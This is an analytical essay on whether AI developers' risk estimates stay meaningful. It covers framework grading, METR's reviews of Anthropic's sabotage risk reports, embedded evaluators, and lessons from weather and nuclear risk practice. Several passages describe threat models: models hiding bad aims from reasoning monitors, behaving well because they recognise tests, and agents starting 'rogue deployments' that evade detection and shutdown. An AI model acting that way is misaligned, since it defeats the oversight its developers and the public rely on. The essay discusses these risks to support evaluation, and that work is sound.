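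The split also leaves the more informative analysis with weaker legal backing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. But Anthropic can rewrite that policy whenever it likes, and did so two months later. If the voluntary reports became embarrassing, the company could shorten them and still meet its legal duties. So far the arrangement seems to have helped candour more than hurt it, but only because Anthropic has chosen to keep writing the longer reports.

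### Grading the frameworks

The same study, which SaferAI first published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework didn't mention the practice to 100% if it described the practice in exemplary detail. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 developers' provisions for each criterion.

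| Area | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Even the best provisions combined scored poorly on risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company accepts and how it measures that risk. Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. Most also scored near zero for looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

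Unlike the state lawmakers, these graders give credit for probabilities, but a company would get the same credit if its executives never looked at them. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A developer can score well for having a capability threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model.

Someone who reads only the final document can also miss how it came about. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds. The final version, released in August 2025, left those thresholds out. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although its framework committed the company to sharing such results.

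Rankings depend on what the graders count. Meta scored 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%, because its framework was more explicit. A rival scorecard that also covered the companies' wider safety work gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so favouritism would be fairly easy to spot. But G42's rank suggests that a company can raise its grade by learning what graders want to read.

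Low grades are more informative than high ones. If a framework is full of phrases like "as appropriate", outsiders can't predict what the company will do or show that it broke a promise. A high grade means the promises are clear, but the company may not keep them. To find out whether the grades measure safety, researchers would have to compare them with what the developers did later, such as how often they released a model without the tests they had promised.

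### What METR found when it checked the reasoning

Reviewers can learn more if the company shows them the evidence behind its document. METR first did this kind of review for Anthropic in 2025, on a pilot report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report. Two more reviews followed in 2026.

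| Review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence | Anthropic prepared a revised text |

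In October, METR mainly objected that a model might act on bad aims without stating them in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see them. In March, METR worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of what the model could not do.

Much of that evidence came from a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, since Anthropic questioned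 the people who had given the worrying answer. The sample was also small. If one in ten Anthropic researchers had believed the model could do the job, there would still have been a 19% chance that none of the 16 did.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

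METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes but better evidence about what the model can do, because millions of users would probably notice a surprising new ability quickly.

These reviews count partly against the fourth premise, since METR looked beyond the document and rejected some of its reasoning. But the reviews mostly led to changes in the document. Anthropic clarified claims and added information but left its ratings unchanged. The March review could not have affected the launch of Opus 4.6, because the model was already on sale. METR did recommend changes to the safeguards, such as monitoring nearly all of the work that Anthropic's staff do with its coding agent, instead of about 10%. Adopting that advice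 would be better evidence of the reviews' influence than corrections to the document.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March review, so readers might suspect that only favourable reviews are published. As one protection, METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

### Four companies in one report

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader assessment that didn't start from any company's document. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not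 make it very hard to detect and shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. They could also have METR redact or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it depends on good relations with the companies. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR thus faces a mild form of the penalty for candour that employees face, and it deserves credit for saying so.

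Critics' objection to Anthropic's ratings also applies to METR's main conclusion, which is stated in words where a reader might want numbers. "Plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, but without a figure for the spring, readers of the next report will find it hard to tell how far the risk has risen. METR was independent of the company but still didn't state a probability, perhaps because it judged that a number would suggest more precision than it had.

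### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work within Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can no longer veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

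A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
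| Publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | The same, and nothing about internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the OpenAI programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work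 as essential.

The best evidence of what such access can reveal is an assessment that METR published on 5 November, after almost three months of seeing private data at Anthropic. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic considered it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

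METR also gave its own estimates. Most of the team thought that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Readers can dispute these estimates, and a later assessment can show whether the pace has changed. The estimates don't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because much of the company's research is not well specified.

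The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if faster progress is itself the danger. Outsiders have gained a second opinion from people with less to lose from an unwelcome answer, but they can check METR's reasoning only a little better than they could check Anthropic's.

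An outside evaluator's independence depends partly on money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. These evaluators are therefore more independent than the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Other arrangements are more commercial. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

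Refusing payment doesn't remove all of METR's ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses. The access still has some value, because METR exposed the gap between Anthropic's public and private wording without any power to compel the company.

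Whether embedded evaluators can prevent decay depends on what executives do with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives findings one way to influence decisions, because the complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. The committee, but not the public, will also see what Transluce learns about internal-only models.

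## What has kept risk numbers honest elsewhere, and what a safety team can copy

Weather forecasters and nuclear engineers have produced risk numbers for decades, and people still act on them, so routine estimates don't always become paperwork. The two fields kept their numbers useful in different ways, and an AI developer can copy only some of those methods.

### Weather forecasts and daily feedback

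In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, argued that every weather forecast should include a number showing how sure the forecaster was. He tried this on 1,951 predictions, and *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports the results. The predictions he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time. Those he marked "doubtful" came true 78.7% of the time, which is more often than most readers would have guessed from the word.

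The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. Lichtenstein and colleagues report on more than 16,800 of its forecasts for the period immediately ahead, made from April 1967 to March 1968. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only three percentage points. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was five points.

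Most people do far worse. When experimenters asked for ranges that should contain the right answer 98% of the time, the right answer fell outside them 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters also had to learn to give accurate probabilities. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels, perhaps because the public complains more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited forecasters' later improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities.

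Daily feedback doesn't help if nobody uses it. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked the forecasts on a commercial forecaster's website for 42 US locations over 14 months. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The site made that forecast 4,930 times, so there was plenty of evidence of the error.

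The likely cause was the company's editing software. When forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", the software adjusted the probabilities to fit. It seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as almost the same, because they all counted as dry. An AI developer would risk the same error if it agreed on the word "low" and then asked someone to turn it into a percentage.

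The government's forecasters did better than The Weather Channel's. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) studied almost 13 million forecasts and found that The Weather Channel's mostly added no skill to the government's. The software explains the error well enough without assuming that a commercial forecaster exaggerates rain to avoid complaints.

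### Nuclear power since the Reactor Safety Study

A reactor operator can work a lifetime without seeing a meltdown, so nuclear engineers could not rely on daily feedback to judge the risk. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Until then, regulators had concentrated on whether a plant could survive a few severe accidents, above all the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe. The study traced many possible sequences of failures and calculated the chance of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

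The summary claimed more boldly that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, at one chance in a million per year. Critics attacked the figures, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978, the group reported that it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The group also called the summary a poor description of the full report, but recommended using the method more widely. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

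Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the big pipe break did. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, although one accident could not confirm its estimate of the total risk. The study had also modelled only two plants, neither of the same design as Three Mile Island.

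In 1988, the NRC asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and operators generally did so by building a risk model. The NRC also maintains its own models of the plants, so its staff can redo an operator's calculation. Under decision rules the NRC published in 1998, an operator that wants to change its plant estimates how much the change would add to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC generally accepts an addition below 1 in a million, examines one between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 more closely, and normally refuses anything larger. These estimates easily pass the tenfold test for decay, because the NRC would probably accept a change that added 1 in 2 million but would examine it more closely if the figure were ten times higher.

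Operators also use the models to plan repairs. Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000, but runs at a rate of 10 in 100,000 while a backup generator is out of service. A two-week repair then adds

(0.00010 − 0.00002) × 14/365 ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. Under the industry's guidance, an addition above 1 in a million calls for extra precautions, such as postponing work on the other generator. Operators normally avoid any repair that would add more than 1 in 100,000.

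The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) and later work that nobody can test the headline numbers. Showing with 95% confidence that meltdowns happen less than once per 20,000 reactor-years would take about 60,000 reactor-years without one, or 150 years for the world's roughly 400 reactors. By 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had melted five cores, or one for every 2,900 reactor-years. Defenders reply that Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike Western ones, and that Fukushima's operator had underestimated tsunamis. Downer argues that experts can explain away every accident like this, so none ever counts against the method.

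Downer is right about total risk, but his objection is weaker against comparisons. A model that leaves out tsunamis may understate a plant's total risk tenfold and still correctly show that a generator repair temporarily raises the risk of other accidents. Much of the everyday use of these models relies on such comparisons. NASA's risk assessments were likewise more useful for choosing between shuttle upgrades than for deciding whether to fly.

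### Four conditions, and which of them AI developers meet

These cases suggest four conditions that help to keep a risk number honest.

| Condition | US weather service | US nuclear power | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive quickly | Yes | For parts, not meltdowns | For safeguards, not catastrophes |
| The estimator doesn't own the product | Yes | No | No |
| A reviewer can redo the analysis | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
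| Someone has fixed a decision rule beforehand | No | Yes | Partly |

Neither weather forecasting nor nuclear power meets all four conditions. The weather service has no rule for when people should carry an umbrella, but anyone with a rain gauge can catch a bad forecast. Nuclear operators estimate the risk of their own plants and benefit from a low estimate, so the NRC relies on its own models and on fixed limits.

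AI developers resemble nuclear operators more than weather forecasters. They estimate the risk of their own products, and the outcome that matters most may never happen. So they need capable reviewers and fixed rules, but they are weak on both. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use proprietary internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Embedded evaluators can see more, but the company sets the terms of their work. Capability thresholds are decision rules of a sort, but developers can reword them.

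*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that progress depends on independent evaluation and on institutions that can keep risk models up to date. The NRC provides something close to this. A safety team can't create a regulator, but it can introduce some of these conditions inside its own company.

### Scored forecasts about safeguards

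A team can get fast feedback by forecasting failures of its own safeguards. For example, it might estimate the chance that an audit within six months will find the biological filters switched off for some of the company's traffic. At Anthropic in May 2025, an accurate estimate would have been higher than anyone there seems to have thought.

Suppose a team answers twenty such questions, and six months later the audits give these results.

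| Forecast | Questions | Failures found | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 30% | 6 | 3 | 1.74 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 4.28 |

In the first row, each of the two failures adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and each of the eight safeguards that worked adds 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is the average over all 20 questions, 4.28 / 20 = 0.214, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the team's forecasts were somewhat informative. But if its probabilities had been right, the team could have expected a score of about 0.156 and only 5.2 failures.

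Eight failures suggest that the team is too optimistic, but the evidence is weak. If the failures were independent, a calibrated team would see eight or more about one time in ten. If the pattern continued for two years, with 32 failures in 80 questions, the chance of a calibrated team doing that badly would fall below 1 in 500. A team should therefore expect to learn little from its first round.

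The result is even less informative about catastrophic risk. Suppose the team also puts the chance of a catastrophe in the same six months at 0.05%, while a critic says 5%. If nothing happens, adding this as a twenty-first question would leave the critic's average score only about 0.0001 worse than the team's, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold on the question that matters most.

But the forecasts can correct an input to the catastrophe estimate. If that estimate assumes that a filter and a monitor each have a 10% chance of being off, and the true figure is 20%, the chance that both are off is four times what the team thought, even if they fail independently. Two failures in ten are too few to establish 20%, since the true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. Asking more safeguard questions also can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

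Practice may also improve the team's judgement on kinds of question it hasn't practised. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight people spent four days estimating probabilities about coloured dots, general knowledge and weights, with feedback on their calibration. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on an unfamiliar task, comparing the meanings of words, than eight people who had received no feedback. The experiment was small, and all the tasks had answers that the experimenters could look up. It doesn't show that skill with 30% forecasts carries over to one-in-a-thousand risks.

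Scored forecasts can become paperwork if the team picks easy questions. If a team forecasts a 2% chance of failure for each of twenty safeguards that almost never fail, it will probably earn a near-perfect score without anyone learning anything. More seriously, a team can improve its score by not looking for faults, because a question about whether anyone will *find* a fault resolves as "no" if nobody checks. Someone outside the team should write the questions and specify the audit that will settle each one.

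### What happened to prediction markets

Some companies have used prediction markets to collect forecasts from their employees, who trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 54 cents, the price implies a 54% chance of the event. These markets are meant to bring out bad news that people would hesitate to tell a manager.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which the published version (2015) does not name. The markets beat the companies' own experts at all three. The markets' average squared error was about 27% lower for demand for Google's products, 26% lower for Ford's weekly car sales, and 8 to 9% lower for the economic figures that the third company forecast. The Ford result is the most impressive because Ford employs professional sales forecasters, but it covers only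 78 forecasts, and a gap that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines. They priced contracts on finishing a project on time roughly 24 percentage points too high. Members of the project teams and their friends tended to trade optimistically, while other knowledgeable employees bet against them. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years studied, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. This is a reason for a safety team to include forecasters who don't run the safeguards.

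Corporate prediction markets have produced good forecasts, but *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) found that many well-known companies had tried them and most had soon stopped. Google's market closed after its main advocates left, although the company later started another. Yagudin and colleagues are unsure why companies keep abandoning these markets. They suspect that useful questions are hard to write, that the markets take a lot of work to run, and that managers struggle to connect the prices to decisions. They also think the markets are socially disruptive because they take away people's excuses. They advised the company that commissioned their report not to set one up.

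Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they believe most readers would have heard of. They can't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the stories, but these are unusually direct examples of an organisation penalising candour. Some of the managers may have had a better reason, because a market that reveals that a major project will probably fail can create inside information, which limits when employees may trade the company's shares. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. Anthropic would face the same difficulty now that it has public shareholders.

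A prediction market would be a poor fit for most safety teams. It needs many traders, and if they traded on whether a filter will fail, they could all infer from the price where the company expects to be weak. A few people who write down their probabilities separately can get much of the benefit with less work and less risk of exposing those weaknesses.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can now answer such questions for little money. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In September, the institute launched a public dashboard of four leading models' estimates of catastrophic risks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause a disaster killing at least 10% of the world's population.

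| Period | Median of four AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts answered a similar question a few months earlier. The models can update their forecasts whenever the news changes, and can forecast many periods and levels of harm. They can also make conditional forecasts. Assuming faster AI progress than each model predicted raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

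These forecasts weaken two premises of the argument that risk quantification decays into paperwork, because they cost little and a model faces no career penalty for giving a high number. But the benchmark can only show how well models forecast events whose outcomes are already known, so it provides little evidence about how well they forecast a catastrophe in 2050. The four models' estimates for that year range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products create the risk, each trained two of them.

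A safety team can probably make the best use of AI models by having them answer the same safeguard questions as the staff. If a model with access to the same records scores better than the people who run the safeguards, executives have a reason to ask why. The estimates become unreliable if the team can choose which model to quote or keep rewording the question until the number falls. For example, quoting only the most optimistic of the four models would cut the estimate for 2050 from 6% to 1.5%. The team should choose the models and the wording in advance and publish every answer.

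### Two estimates and the gap between them

A company can also publish two estimates of the same risk, one from the owner of the model or safeguard and one from an independent reviewer who hasn't seen the owner's figure. If the owner says 0.2% and the reviewer says 2%, readers can't tell who is right, but they can see that the estimate depends heavily on who makes it. Publishing only the owner's figure would hide that.

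The best evidence that comparing risk estimates can expose bias comes from US banks that shared loans. Comparing their estimates for the same loans revealed a bias before any borrower had to default. METR's work at Anthropic similarly exposed a gap between the company's public and private wording. Neither example shows that publishing such a gap makes the next estimate more honest, but publication does give the estimate's owner a reason to expect questions.

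The practice decays if the two estimators learn to agree. They may discuss the case informally beforehand, or the company may keep hiring reviewers whose numbers are close to its own. Both should submit sealed estimates before they talk, and the company should publish those estimates and any revisions. If the gap shrinks from tenfold to nothing over a few reports and nobody can say what evidence closed it, the reviewer has probably stopped being independent. Even honest agreement can mislead, because both people may rely on the same flawed tests.

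The company also needs a rule for handling a large gap between estimates. It could act on the higher estimate until further tests settle the question, which would give the owner a reason to help with the tests.

### Numbers behind the words

The easiest of these measures is to give each verbal rating a numerical range. "Very low" might mean a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, "low" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "moderate" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Readers would then know that moving from "very low" to "low" could mean a tenfold rise.

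The intelligence scale that Friedman and colleagues tested lost little accuracy, but a company would need finer divisions among low probabilities to describe catastrophes. With records like Cooke's, a forecaster can also define a probability word by how often the predictions that used it came true. A safety team could do this for safeguard failures, though not for catastrophes.

Numerical ranges for verbal ratings lose their meaning when people choose the rating before the number, as The Weather Channel's forecasters did. Ranges also give writers a reason to keep estimates just below a boundary, so repeated estimates there are a warning sign. Teams can reduce both problems by recording the number and its uncertainty before anyone discusses the rating, and by publishing the number alongside the rating.

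### A log of changed decisions

None of these measures shows whether anyone uses the estimates. To find out, a company can log each decision that an estimate changed, along with the original plan, the new plan and who made the change.

Prediction markets inside companies seem to have influenced a few decisions. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that Google had failed for six quarters to fill an important post, and that employees betting in its market had predicted this. Google then changed its plans for the new team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. Ford said it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner from future models because of trading in its market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that Ford's market was the least accurate of those they studied, so an estimate can influence a decision without being accurate.

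Stronger evidence than a log is hard to get. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to randomly choose which of Google's goals would have a prediction market, to see whether a market made success more likely. They gave up because even Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. An AI developer that releases a handful of major models a year has far fewer decisions to compare, so a log may be the best evidence it can offer.

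A log decays when staff fill it in afterwards and credit the risk estimate with delays that would have happened anyway. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would look impressive in a log even if no estimate had influenced it. To prevent this, executives should write down their plan, and the figure that would change it, before they see the estimate. The log should also include estimates that changed nothing. A year of those doesn't prove decay if the risks stayed well below the figures executives wrote down.
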